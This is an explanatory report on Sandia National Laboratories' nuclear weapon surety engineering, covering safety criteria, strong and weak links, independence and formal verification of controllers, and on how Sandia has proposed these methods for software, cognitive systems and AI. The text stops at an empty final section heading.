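# Sandia's Nuclear Weapon Surety Tradition as a Model for Assuring AI

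## How does Sandia keep a nuclear weapon from detonating by accident?

Surety engineering is a set of methods for building systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories developed it for US nuclear weapons, which must work whenever the president authorizes their use and must never detonate otherwise, even in a plane crash or a fuel fire. Since the late 1990s, Sandia's staff have recommended these methods to designers of other dangerous systems, including software, and more loosely to AI developers. Much of surety engineering came from work on preventing accidental nuclear detonation, which the United States has never had.

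Sandia is a federal laboratory with its main sites in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Livermore, California. A Honeywell subsidiary runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the arm of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The other two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosive package, which contains the fissile material and the conventional explosive that compresses it. Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear parts, such as the electronics that arm and fire the weapon. In the Sandia news release *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence*, officials also describe the laboratory as "lead systems integrator", which must make all the parts work together until the weapon is dismantled.

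### Why "always" and "never" conflict

Surety is Sandia's word for justified confidence that a system will operate as planned in expected and unexpected circumstances. *What is Surety*, a 1999 brochure from Sandia National Laboratories, lists reliability, safety, security and use control as parts of surety. Use control means the devices and procedures that let authorized people fire a weapon in time and that stop or delay everyone else. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the federal order now in force, includes safety, security and use control but not reliability, while the Defense Department also includes reliability.

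Preventing accidental detonation can make a weapon less reliable. Sandia's staff call the combined requirement "always/never": the weapon must always work when authorized and never work otherwise. Every barrier to an accidental detonation is also on the path that an authorized detonation has to take. A switch that operates correctly 999 times in 1,000 will turn one authorized launch in 1,000 into a dud, and a second switch of the same quality roughly doubles the loss. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Army resisted for this reason in the late 1950s, when Sandia's engineers wanted to add sensing switches to missile warheads. The objection had merit because safety devices can be complicated. A single electrical safety device in the W76-1, a submarine-launched warhead, has 250 pieces, and technicians assemble such devices by hand, according to Sandia Lab News'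 *Stronglinks* (2013).

### From crashes to numerical limits

Crews kept the nuclear material for the earliest bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight, so that a crash beforehand could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons, which need less upkeep and suit missiles, where nobody can insert a capsule in flight. Because sealed weapons always contain their nuclear material, safety now depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators.

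Many of those switches ran on small motors powered by the aircraft's 28-volt supply, and a loose wire in a wreck could deliver the same voltage. Other devices sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a falling bomb, which an accidental drop also produces. In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Weaver, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb, and only a single low-voltage switch remained set to "safe".

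Two later crashes made the problem public. In January 1966 a B-52 with four nuclear weapons collided with its refueling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the weapons went off on impact and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 with four weapons crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four. Neither crash produced a nuclear yield. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, notes that these were the only two US accidents to spread nuclear material widely.

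On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter that fixed how improbable an accidental detonation had to be. Engineers still call its limits the Walske criteria. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the wording, which sets different limits for two kinds of conditions:

- In normal environments, meaning the storage, transport and operation that the military expects, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
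- In abnormal environments, meaning accident conditions in which a weapon need not work but must stay safe, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the first step of deliberate use. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) quotes a later federal version with the same numbers and units, and the U.S. Department of Energy repeated them in 2026. A companion rule covers the explosive package. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

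Much of the purpose of Walske's limits was to specify what each probability referred to. Before 1968, some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation given an accident, while others included the chance of the accident itself. A stated figure might cover one weapon or all of them, over a year or a lifetime. In a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, a chance of one in a million per weapon comes to about one in a hundred overall. Walske's accident limit applies to the chance of a detonation once an accident has happened, so a designer cannot meet it by arguing that accidents are rare.

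Work on the criteria probably began before the Thule crash, although the crashes at Palomares and Thule gave the criteria urgency. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by the first manager of Sandia's nuclear safety department, dates the work to 1967–1968. Wolfgang presents the criteria as a reaction to both crashes.

### Why Sandia stopped relying on probability estimates

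A limit of one in a million is nearly impossible to demonstrate by testing. According to Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, some 700 flawless tests give only 50% confidence that a safeguard meets a one-in-1,000 requirement, and only for one particular set of conditions. This is because, if a device fails once in 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing *n* trials without a failure is 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops to one half at about 693. For one in a million, the same arithmetic calls for roughly 693,000 tests, many of which would destroy the hardware, and nobody builds that many warheads.

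Calculation worked no better. Stevens recalls contractors' analyses that claimed extremely small probabilities without data to support them. His department tried a computer analysis on a mock circuit, nominally for an electric stove, that used switching typical of early weapons. The program found far more potential failure paths than anyone could examine.

When engineers burned hardware in tests, charred circuit boards conducted electricity and wires made new connections. Designers had assumed that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuit, or that a short to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Sandia displayed the results to visiting officials in a "burned board room." Plummer and Greenwood (1998) argue in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that the basic error was expecting charred insulation and melted solder to make the weapon safe, when engineers could have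 designed its response to an accident.

Stevens's group could not predict everything a weapon might do in a fire, so it decided that engineers should choose one safe response in advance, build it in, and test whether it occurred. By mid-1969 the group had outlined what Sandia now calls Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The scheme starts with *isolation*, which means putting the parts needed for detonation inside an "exclusion region", behind barriers that block the energy that could set them off. The main worry is electricity, so the barriers form a closed metal cage, though heat and mechanical shock are also concerns. The barrier needs a gate to let in the firing energy, because a completely sealed weapon would be safe but useless.

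*Incompatibility* means that the weapon should respond only to energy or signals that accidents and nature will not reproduce. This limits which signals can be used to open the gate. For example, Wolfgang mentions that designers do not use 440-volt three-phase power as an enabling signal, because commercial power lines carry it. Incompatibility also affects how well the barrier must work. Donnell points out that every barrier leaks a little, and that how much leakage is tolerable depends on the energy that the parts inside respond to.

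The gate is a strong link, a rugged device that keeps the path to detonation open-circuited until it receives the intended signal. Plummer and Greenwood compare it to a combination lock. Two independent motors or solenoids have to move a mechanism in a set pattern, often of 24 steps, before it closes the path. Engineers analyze each pattern, or "unique signal", to make sure the odds of a natural source generating it are far below one in a million. Most strong links allow only one try. After a wrong step the mechanism locks, and further inputs neither advance nor reset it. Designers also avoid storing the crew's part of the signal inside the weapon, so a short circuit cannot release it. The lock-up favors "never" at the expense of "always", since a garbled signal from an authorized crew would also leave a dud.

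Barriers and strong links eventually fail if a fire is hot enough. *Inoperability* means making the weapon predictably lose the ability to function before that happens. Designers do this with a weak link, a part that detonation requires and that is designed to fail early and irreversibly in an accident. As Donnell puts it, isolation has to last until the weapon can no longer work.

### One weapon in a fire

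Wolfgang works through the sequence with an imaginary warhead on a truck that crashes, brings down a power line and later catches fire. The warhead has an ordinary internal safety switch and two strong links in series, with the weak link behind them. In many real weapons, the weak link is the capacitor that stores the charge for the detonators.

The crash wrecks the ordinary switch, and designers make the worst-case assumption that current can now bypass it. Electricity from the power line reaches the exclusion region, but both strong links stay open because neither receives its pattern. Sandia counts each strong link as failing in at most one in 1,000 such accidents, and both together in at most one in a million. The capacitor is still intact at this stage, so safety depends entirely on the strong links.

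As a fire heats the metal, engineers can no longer be sure the strong links will work, and at some temperature the barrier may open. By then the low-melting materials in the capacitor have failed, so even if current gets through, the capacitor can't store the charge needed to fire the detonators. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to a contest between a steel padlock and an ice cream bar.

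The capacitor has to fail before the strong link does, and that depends on where the two parts are placed. If the strong link sits in a hot spot while the capacitor stays cool, the strong link can fail first. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge this weakness in the first generation of the hardware, where the two parts were not always close together. Even if the capacitor fails first, the conventional explosive can still burn or explode and scatter plutonium, as happened at Palomares. Designers have other measures against that hazard, including explosives that are harder to set off.

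### The preference for passive safeguards

Sandia prefers passive safeguards to active ones, a preference Brewer explains by comparing a wall with an airbag. The airbag is active because a sensor has to detect the crash and trigger inflation, while the wall works without any signal. An active device needs working sensors, power and wiring during an accident that may destroy them. A locked strong link only has to stay locked. A weak link does have to change state, but it does so by melting, and engineers can measure the melting point beforehand and check it in production.

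Passive safeguards also require fewer guesses about the accident. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five nuclear weapons to severe cold and then intense heat. The original designers had not planned for that combination. No list of accident scenarios will be complete, so Sandia looks for responses that hold across scenarios.

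Passive features are preferred, but Brewer accepts active ones where the physics behind them is well established in the relevant conditions. For work on nuclear explosives, the U.S. Department of Energy's first choice is to eliminate the hazard. Its second is to use engineered safeguards, passive ones before active ones, and its last is to rely on procedures where engineered safeguards are inadequate.

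### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

The one-in-a-million figure for two strong links comes from multiplying their failure probabilities, each 1 in 1,000. For normal environments, Sandia adds a third safeguard of the same quality, which brings the figure to one in a billion. Multiplying is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and even a slight tendency to fail together makes the actual risk much higher than the calculated one.

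Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 accidents, and that 1% of those failures come from a common cause that defeats both at once. The 1% is an illustrative figure and not Sandia's. The probability that both fail is then

0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the Walske limit, and the common cause accounts for nine tenths of it. Better parts help less than one would expect. If each safeguard failed only once in 10,000 accidents, true independence would give one in 100 million, but with the same 1% of shared failures the pair would still fail about once in a million.

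Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, gives the example of a lightning strike that short-circuits one part of a system, melts another, burns a third and moves a solenoid to an unsafe position. A reviewer who looked only for identical failures would miss the connection. Brewer also concedes that where data are scarce, as they usually are for nuclear accidents, calling two failures independent is a matter of judgment. Designers have to support that judgment by making the safeguards differ in how they work, when they operate and where they sit. In one of Brewer's examples, one interlock takes ten seconds to move and a second must then operate within 0.3 seconds or re-latch, so a single stray pulse is unlikely to operate both.

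The W76-1 warhead has one electrical and one magnetic strong link. Ideally, each strong link in a weapon would have its own weak link, but Plummer and Greenwood report that there often isn't enough space.

Designers who share a mistaken assumption can build it into every safeguard, creating another common cause of failure. Sandia therefore has people outside the design groups look for dependencies the designers missed. Brewer describes a safety assessment department with its own funding and managers, which reports directly to the laboratory's executives and can challenge any aspect of nuclear safety during a weapon's life. Because its funding and performance reviews are separate, a project manager under schedule pressure cannot punish an unwelcome finding. The assessors list where a weapon departs from the safety principles, but do not grade it as acceptable or unacceptable.

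Sandia says the department began in 1968, but its current role seems to have developed later. Stevens remembers a group that invented safety concepts and advised the weapon projects but was not responsible for assessing or certifying their work.

Even with outside assessors, the final claim that a weapon meets the Walske criteria is still an argument. According to Brewer's slides, Sandia "asserts" compliance, drawing on basic physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

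### Four levels of surety

In 1999 Sandia arranged these ideas into a scale that runs from household goods to nuclear weapons. The worse the consequences of failure, the higher the level a system needs. Sandia Technology's *Confidence by Design* (1999) gives more everyday examples.

| Level | What provides the confidence | Sandia's examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary reliability, with repair or compensation after a failure | Manufactured goods under warranty |
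| II | Trained people who step in before harm occurs | Commercial air travel, most military operations |
| III | Engineered safeguards | Automatic reactor cooling, airbags, older nuclear weapons |
| IV | The laws of nature and mathematics, as far as possible | Modern nuclear weapons |

The step from Level II to Level III reflects distrust of human judgment in unfamiliar situations. Sandia National Laboratories granted in the brochure that skilled crews adapt well, but people sometimes interpret a new situation through old expectations, with disastrous results. The step from Level III to Level IV corresponds to the change, after the burned circuit boards, from adding safety devices to choosing materials whose physical behavior makes the weapon safe. By 1990 only half the stockpile had the newer design.

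Level IV is partly an aspiration because even a safeguard based on a law of nature, such as a melting point, depends on people to choose the right material, install it in the right place and keep the wrong part out of the assembly. The U.S. Department of Energy similarly concedes in its order that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

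## How has Sandia presented surety as a model for other systems and for AI?

Sandia presented the four levels to an outside audience before publishing them in 1999. Since then, its staff have proposed surety methods for airports, schools, software agents, computer models of human thinking and, in 2016, AI by name. Some of these proposals explicitly take nuclear weapons as the model, while others use only the vocabulary of surety.

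### The 1998 workshop

On September 23, 1998, Sandia invited people who developed or oversaw dangerous systems to a workshop at the National Academy of Sciences building in Washington. Joan Woodard, the Sandia vice president who chaired it, said that before 1945 engineers could build something, see whether it worked and fix it if it did not, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia Washington workshop participants say 'surety' message needs refining*. Nuclear weapons made the consequences of failure more serious, so Sandia developed a more systematic approach, which it later used for reactor safety and the transport of nuclear materials. Woodard argued that modern technology was becoming so complex and interconnected that other fields now needed this approach too.

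Pace VanDevender, the workshop's technical coordinator, then explained the method. A Sandia team had collected the best practices of engineers who build high-consequence systems and condensed them into four levels and eight "approaches". To improve a system, engineers would identify its current level and adopt the practices of the next one up, which VanDevender admitted was harder than it sounded. Sandia's speakers then estimated the current level of each of eleven application areas and recommended a higher one. The areas included aviation safety, critical infrastructure, software reliability, school security, nuclear reactor operations and nuclear materials management.

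Guests discussed the areas in small groups. The groups on aviation, infrastructure, software and schools generally liked the method. Some others doubted that it was mature enough, or that it could add anything to reactor operations and nuclear materials management, the fields closest to nuclear weapons, where safety had been a priority for decades. David Boyle, a nuclear engineering professor at Texas A&M University, said the principles were not new to nuclear materials specialists, but welcomed the effort to spread them.

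In a vote at the end of the day, about 78% of the guests from outside Sandia agreed "much" or "very much" that the method was worth developing further, and only 3% agreed "little" or "very little". Fewer (45%) thought the workshop itself was worth their time, and 23% did not. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sandia had chosen the guests from its current and potential partners, and because it is easier to agree that a method should be developed further than that it would work in your own field.

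VanDevender concluded that the guests had understood and used the definition of surety and the four levels, but that the eight approaches were too complicated to use in a single day. VanDevender suggested that Sandia keep the approaches to itself for now and write a textbook about them. The approaches were meant as templates for solving surety problems, so without them outsiders could rate a system but had less guidance on how to improve it.

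Ray Bair, a retired Sandia employee, proposed a nonprofit Institute for Surety Science and Engineering, which would hold conferences, publish a journal and give annual awards. Sandia set aside money for fiscal year 1999 to help start it, but it is unclear whether the institute opened. Bair's proposed institute was separate from the Southwest Surety Institute, which Sandia and three universities formed in 1996 to teach security engineering (Garcia, *Development of security engineering curricula at US universities*).

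### Surety for "any system"

Sandia National Laboratories made bolder claims in its 1999 brochure. It wrote that the weapons program "shows that complex, high-consequence systems do not have to fail", and it offered fifty years of weapons experience as the foundation for protecting power grids, banks and telephone networks. Its main evidence was that no US weapon had ever detonated by accident. However, Sandia's modern safety design cannot account for all of that record, because the crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule happened before the design existed.

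Sandia Technology went further and presented surety as a way to make any system work "exactly as planned every time in every circumstance". Some of its examples resemble weapon surety. For example, Sandia was studying window glass that breaks into slow-moving, sandlike granules, so that a bomb or hurricane would not fill a building with flying shards. As with a weak link, the designer accepts that the part will fail and chooses a material that fails harmlessly.

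Other examples have little in common with weapon safety. A pilot program in a New Mexico high school used cameras, sensors, metal detectors, a security guard and drug-detection kits for parents. The journal credits the pilot with cutting theft by 98% and truancy by 35%, though it cost more than most schools could afford. For electronics, Sandia's Ted Dellin proposed finding all the sources of failure, building models to predict them and then designing for reliability. Stevens's weapon safety group had given up on predicting every failure. By 1999, Sandia was using "surety" for almost any careful effort to prevent failure.

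### Software agents

Sandia was also considering autonomous software by then. Goldsmith, in *Assurance in Agent-Based Systems*, a 1999 position paper, predicted that groups of software agents would operate for years inside larger information systems and gradually improve them. An agent here is a program that can deliberate and act on its own. Goldsmith argued that using such agents where failure would be serious requires matching protection, and confidence that the system as a whole will behave predictably. Sandia's research agenda dealt with surety at three layers:

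- **The single agent.** Designers must protect each agent against its own possible failures and against attackers.
- **Communication among agents.** Agents need secure communications and a way to identify collaborators they can trust.
- **The behavior of the whole.** Designers need methods for getting the performance and surety they want from a large system whose behavior emerges from many interacting agents.

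The third layer least resembles weapon safety. A warhead's designers decide in advance what its parts are and how they connect, and they want the safety devices to behave the same way for decades. Goldsmith's agents, by contrast, were supposed to change the system they belonged to, and the group might be unsound even if each agent were sound.

Goldsmith's abstract uses Sandia's term "surety" and defines it as safety, security and reliability, but does not mention nuclear weapons. It describes the problems Sandia was working on but does not propose an equivalent of a strong link or a weak link.

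### Weapon principles for "cognitive systems"

Two reports that Sandia wrote with the University of New Mexico again make the connection to weapons explicit. The first, *Investigating Surety Methodologies for Cognitive Systems* (Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues, 2006), came from a two-month study of the risks of technologies that rely on a plausible computational model of human thinking. Such a system might, for example, stand in for a human expert or adapt to what its operator knows and intends. The report lists nuclear weapons first among the fields where Sandia had reduced risks with surety methods.

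They held focus groups with technical experts, non-technical professionals and members of the public, and reduced the concerns to eleven risks. Sandia's surety specialists then suggested methods for addressing each one. Some suggestions are concrete, such as encryption to control who can see a computer model of a particular person's mind. Others are too general to help a developer much. The specialists listed the same five items for legal liability, ownership and national security: safety principles, reliability analysis, cryptography, risk analysis and quality methods. The authors also recognized that surety could not settle everything, and left questions such as who should benefit from the technology to public policy and democratic decisions.

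Both this report and its successor, Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues (2008), in *A Surety Engineering Framework to Reduce Cognitive Systems Risks*, recommend building cognitive systems on the principles of weapon safety, and cite Sandia's design guide on the subject. The authors reinterpret each principle for software:

- *Isolation* means separating critical components from the rest, so that they cannot interact in undefined ways.
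- *Incompatibility* means designing the interfaces between components so that nobody can make an unintended connection.
- *Inoperability* means that a component stops working in a safe, predictable way under abnormal conditions, before isolation breaks down. Programmers can arrange this through exception handling, which is code that catches errors and responds to them.

They add *independence*, for instance through redundant components with different designs, so that a single failure cannot create a hazard.

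These definitions leave out the physics that made the originals persuasive. A weak link melts even if everything around it has already failed. Exception handling, which Brewer would call an active safeguard, works only if the computer is still running properly and a programmer anticipated that kind of error. Peercy and colleagues concede that cognitive systems may not depend on physical principles as weapons do. Their definitions apply to software components in general and do not address machine learning, where a system learns its behavior from data.

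### Five models and an iris scanner

The 2008 report also contains a framework of five "models", which are templates that a project team fills in for its own system.

The *specification model* sets out what the system must do, how it is structured and what conditions it will face. As in weapon design, the conditions are normal, abnormal or hostile, but "abnormal" here means unintended use instead of fires and crashes. Each requirement should have a criterion for deciding whether the system meets it. The *design model* describes the architecture. Sandia's version has parts for perception, memory and action, but a team can substitute another.

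In the *evaluation model*, the team compares its test evidence with the acceptance criteria and calls any shortfall a "gap". The team looks for the cause and decides whether to fix the gap, accept it or refer it to someone more senior. The *risk model* pairs each gap with a threat that could exploit it, and the team estimates how likely that is and how bad the result would be. The *maturity model* rates the project from Level 0, early research, to Level 3, a certified product for high-consequence use. The team can then see whether its evidence is good enough for the intended use.

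The framework has no fixed limit like Walske's one in a million. Peercy and colleagues caution against treating risk scores as quantities. If a team labels risks from 0 for "very low" to 4 for "very high", it can rank the risks but cannot meaningfully add or multiply the scores.

One case study was a Sandia project to recognize people by their irises from a distance. The first prototype would work at 3 to 5 meters on people who cooperated, the second would work at 10 meters or more, even on people who did not cooperate, and the third would suit a particular customer. Possible uses included passport checks, airport screening and the remote identification of intruders. The project fits the report's definition of a cognitive system only loosely, since it mainly matches images. The report applied the framework at the concept stage, when problems are easier to fix.

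The team's specification treated the distances as requirements and the planned uses as normal conditions. The design used optics that could zoom in on any point in a wide view within about 10 milliseconds, and software to handle people who looked away or wore hats that shaded their eyes. The team planned to evaluate the system by comparing its results with those of a federal iris-recognition challenge. That challenge used cooperative participants at close range, so its results were the best the new system could be expected to achieve.

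The risk model produced the following list:

| What could go wrong | Likelihood | Impact | Gap? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory equipment injures someone | Low | High | No | Existing safety policies |
| The team fails to safeguard test subjects' iris scans | High | High | No | Review by Sandia's human subjects board |
| The optics give poor images at 3 meters or more | High | High | Yes | Quick demonstration system, then custom mirrors |
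| Too little light reaches the iris at that distance | High | High | Yes | Special-purpose solution at a later stage |
| Software from Carnegie Mellon University does not work with the optics | Medium | High | Yes | None |
| Sandia cuts the project's funding | Low | Medium | Yes | Keep managers informed of progress |

For all three technical gaps, the only consequence listed is that the project misses its goals. The list is useful for managing a research project, and it exposed one serious technical risk that had no plan to address it. But it has little to do with harm to the people the scanner would observe. The privacy entry is also odd, because it rates both the likelihood and the impact of a privacy failure as high, yet records no gap on the grounds that a board would review the procedures. A review might reduce the risk, but scheduling one doesn't show that the data are safe.

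The paper identifies no abnormal or hostile conditions, although the team was already designing software to defeat people trying to avoid recognition. It also gives no scenarios of misuse or abuse for a device that could identify unwilling people from 10 meters away. Its discussion of privacy covers only the test subjects.

The same template worked better in a second case study, of a computer workstation that tracked its user's attention and mental load. The risks identified there included a supervisor misusing the data to deny someone a promotion. So the results depend heavily on what the people filling in the template think of. Weapon designers guard against an incomplete list by choosing safeguards that work across scenarios, but the 2008 framework has no equally strong protection.

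Peercy and colleagues called the framework "still fairly immature" and recommended trying it on real projects. In 2016, Shaneyfelt, Feddema and James presented a similar framework for AI in *A Surety Engineering Framework and Process*. They proposed to "engineer" ethical, legal and social issues alongside technical ones, and said this could significantly reduce AI's vulnerabilities. Their abstract does not mention nuclear weapons or report any trial of the framework on an AI system.

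### Recent statements on AI

Sandia's leaders have since talked about AI mostly as something the weapons program needs. Jennifer Gaudioso, who directs Sandia's Center for Computing Research, testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024. The testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Gaudioso, 2024), described Sandia's primary mission as keeping the nuclear arsenal safe, secure and reliable. Gaudioso also outlined an AI strategy, whose first item was developing methods to produce "reliable and trustworthy" AI for nuclear deterrence engineering and other national security work. Sandia also pursues this aim through its Trusted AI research program. But Gaudioso did not present weapon surety as a model for achieving it.

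Much of the testimony was about computing power and speed. Gaudioso recalled that Victor Reis, an Energy Department official and a keynote speaker at the 1998 workshop, had warned the weapons laboratories that they had ten years to develop good enough computer simulations or they would have to go back to nuclear testing. The laboratories are now exploring a new kind of AI chip with Cerebras Systems to bring machine learning into their simulations of the stockpile. If engineers come to rely on those simulations to judge whether a weapon is safe, an error in the AI could weaken the case for the weapon's surety.

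Gaudioso also promoted a planned Energy Department initiative to "dramatically accelerate" research through AI. The testimony has little detail on how Sandia would check an AI system, which is unsurprising because the hearing was about economic growth and Gaudioso was arguing that the national laboratories should lead in AI.

The push for speed was stronger at a summit for Sandia's nuclear deterrence staff. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* dates it to March 17–18 without giving a year. The summit was meant to help staff use more AI in their work, and more than 600 people attended in person or online. Brad Boswell, an associate laboratories director, looked forward to never writing reports again and said that AI could give engineers more time to think. Tina Nenoff, who leads Sandia's AI strategy, argued that the United States was approaching a situation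 with "two peer adversaries" and needed faster production. She said Sandia had about nine AI projects for nuclear security, all with funding from the National Nuclear Security Administration.

"Not taking a risk is a risk," said Chrisma Jackson, a director in nuclear deterrence, about colleagues who might be reluctant to use AI. She was talking about how staff do their jobs, not proposing to let AI control a weapon or to relax its safety requirements, so her remark does not break with a tradition that accepts a locked-up weapon over an unsafe one. Delay can also conflict with "always/never", because a replacement part that arrives too late can leave a weapon unreliable. The article quoting her does not mention surety or any method for checking the AI tools it encourages weapon engineers to adopt.

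## How does Sandia assure digital and AI systems today?

Sandia's most demanding software checks apply to the small digital controllers inside weapons, which do not learn from data. Its engineers try to prove mathematically that these controllers cannot do anything forbidden. For AI systems that learn from data, Sandia's published methods produce either measurements, such as error rates on test data, or expert ratings of a system against written criteria.

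### Why controllers call for proof

Sandia is putting more digital parts into weapons because they are easier to adapt as threats change. Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, argue that testing and simulation are good enough for aerodynamics or heat transfer, but not for digital logic. Physical behavior usually changes smoothly, so a part that survives at 500 and 600 degrees will probably survive at 550. Software doesn't change smoothly in this way, so a single input can trigger behavior that does not appear with similar inputs.

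A thousand successful tests show that a controller can work, but not that it will never do something forbidden. In the 2016 poster *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues concluded that only formal methods can ensure the absence of failure. The main formal method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies a stated property.

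Most commercial software is too complicated to verify in full, but weapon controllers are unusually simple. *Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compares them to dishwasher controls. They differ in having many complex safety, security and reliability requirements. Their simplicity makes it feasible to prove that they meet these requirements, and the consequences of failure justify the effort.

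### Proving a "never" property

*Q* (Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) explains Sandia's verification tools with an imaginary coffee maker. The machine waits in a Ready state until someone inserts a coin, then moves to Confirm, where the customer can confirm or cancel. Confirming sets a counter to 0 and starts Brewing. The counter goes up by one with each clock tick. At 2 the coffee is done, so the machine resets the counter and returns to Ready. The design lets the customer cancel brewing and return the machine to Confirm only while the counter is below 2.

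The safety requirement is that the machine must never be in Confirm when the coffee is done. In the notation the tools use, this is

AG !(state = confirm & brew = 2),

where AG means "on all paths, in every state" and the exclamation mark means "not". Three states and three counter values make nine combinations. Starting from Ready with the counter at 0 and following every possible step gives this result:

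| | Counter 0 | Counter 1 | Counter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Reachable | Reachable | Unreachable |
| Confirm | Reachable | Reachable | Unreachable (forbidden) |
| Brewing | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |

Every step from the seven reachable combinations leads to one of those seven, so no sequence of coins and button presses, however long, can produce the forbidden one. This is a proof, so it covers even sequences that nobody thought to test.

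If the designer forgot to block cancellation once the counter reaches 2, a customer who confirmed, waited two ticks and then canceled would put the machine in the forbidden state. Testers who always canceled earlier would miss the mistake. A model checker, a program that explores all reachable states automatically, would find it and list the steps that lead to the forbidden state. Sandia's tools can turn such a list into a test case for the designers.

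"Always" requirements can be harder to express. Pollard and colleagues' second example requires only that some path lead to Confirm, but "always" means that the weapon must work on every path an authorized crew might take.

### From the requirements to the chip

The coffee maker proof is about a diagram, and a real controller runs compiled code. Morris Wright and colleagues describe how Sandia connects the two:

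1. An analyst reads the requirements, which engineers write in English, and translates them by hand into a state machine.
2. Model checkers prove that a more detailed state machine for each component is consistent with the one for the whole system.
3. Another tool, Frama-C, proves that the component's program, written in the language C, matches its state machine.
4. CompCert, a compiler that is itself mathematically verified, translates the program into the binary code that the chip runs.

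Because each layer is consistent with the one above, a property that engineers prove at the top also holds further down.

The chain has weak points. If the requirements are wrong, or the analyst misreads them in the first step, engineers can prove that the controller correctly implements the wrong behavior. CompCert's guarantee does not cover the linker, which joins pieces of compiled code, or the standard C library. As of 2023, Sandia had not yet built an equivalent chain for some of the hardware around the processor, so engineers translated the requirements by hand and sometimes used random testing.

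Size is another problem. Ten independent state machines with seven reachable combinations each would together have about 282 million. Pollard and colleagues had trouble even with fairly small models when more than two or three parts ran in parallel, and some of their files grew to many gigabytes. No technique can verify every possible design, so engineers have to design a controller with the proof in mind.

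A proof about software also assumes that the chip executes it correctly, which a fire might prevent. To allow for such damage, Armstrong and colleagues model a failed sensor as one that can send any value and a damaged logic gate as one that can give any output. If they can still prove the "never" property, it holds no matter what those parts do. This is similar to the weapon designers' search for responses that hold across accident scenarios, but the proof covers only the kinds of damage included in the model. A charred circuit board that makes new connections would need its own model.

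Sandia has published little about how often these methods catch mistakes in real weapons. Slides from PSAAP (2023), a federal program that funds university research for the weapons laboratories, say the methods have "already prevented defects" but do not describe the defects. The public evidence for CompCert is better. Armstrong and colleagues cite an outside study in which randomly generated tests found hundreds of errors in mainstream compilers and none in CompCert's core.

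### The digital assurance campaign

Sandia is spending $45 million over seven years to make assuring digital systems faster and cheaper. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024), existing methods are slow, costly and rarely suited to increasingly complex technology.

Just 266 bits of memory, or about 34 bytes, have more possible states than there are particles in the observable universe (roughly 10^80), and a modern chip with billions of transistors has far more. A tiny electrical disturbance can completely change a chip's behavior, so engineers cannot test a sample of states and assume that the others are similar.

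The campaign concentrates on embedded controllers rather than computers in general. These are the small computers built into weapons, hypersonic vehicles, satellites and critical infrastructure such as nuclear power generators. Its main concern is that they keep functioning, which is closer to "always" than to "never". Researchers consider both accidental faults and an attacker with a nation's resources and one insider. The insider can be a person or something digital, such as a corrupted compiler.

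The campaign's results feed into assurance cases, structured arguments that link a claim about a system to the evidence for it. A proof or a test result can be part of the evidence, but whether the evidence justifies enough confidence is a structured judgment. Sandia plans to try out its methods in three scenarios:

- **Rapid reassessment.** After a technical surprise, such as a new threat or a failed test, the team has two weeks to update its assessment of a controller and propose what to do.
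- **Rapid build.** The team has six months to build a controller with changed requirements and as much assurance as the time allows.
- **100% solution.** The team tries to build an entirely secure and assured controller at any cost. The planners assume this is impossible, but aim for it anyway.

That assumption shows how little Sandia expects from proof alone, even for a small controller with an unlimited budget.

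In December 2024, Sandia National Laboratories invited research proposals for fiscal year 2026 in its *Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign FY26 Call* (2024). The call's four priorities are modeling attackers and hazards, tracing the consequences of failures, detecting tampering with hardware, and combining evidence from different techniques. It does not mention AI, either as a tool for researchers or as something to assure. The public test system is SIDLOC, a commercial satellite application.

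In 2023, Morris Wright and colleagues suggested using machine learning to help compilers produce faster code while keeping a guarantee that the code is correct. Users would not have to trust the learned model, because the guarantee would come from a proof.

### Why Sandia's AI problems differ from industry's

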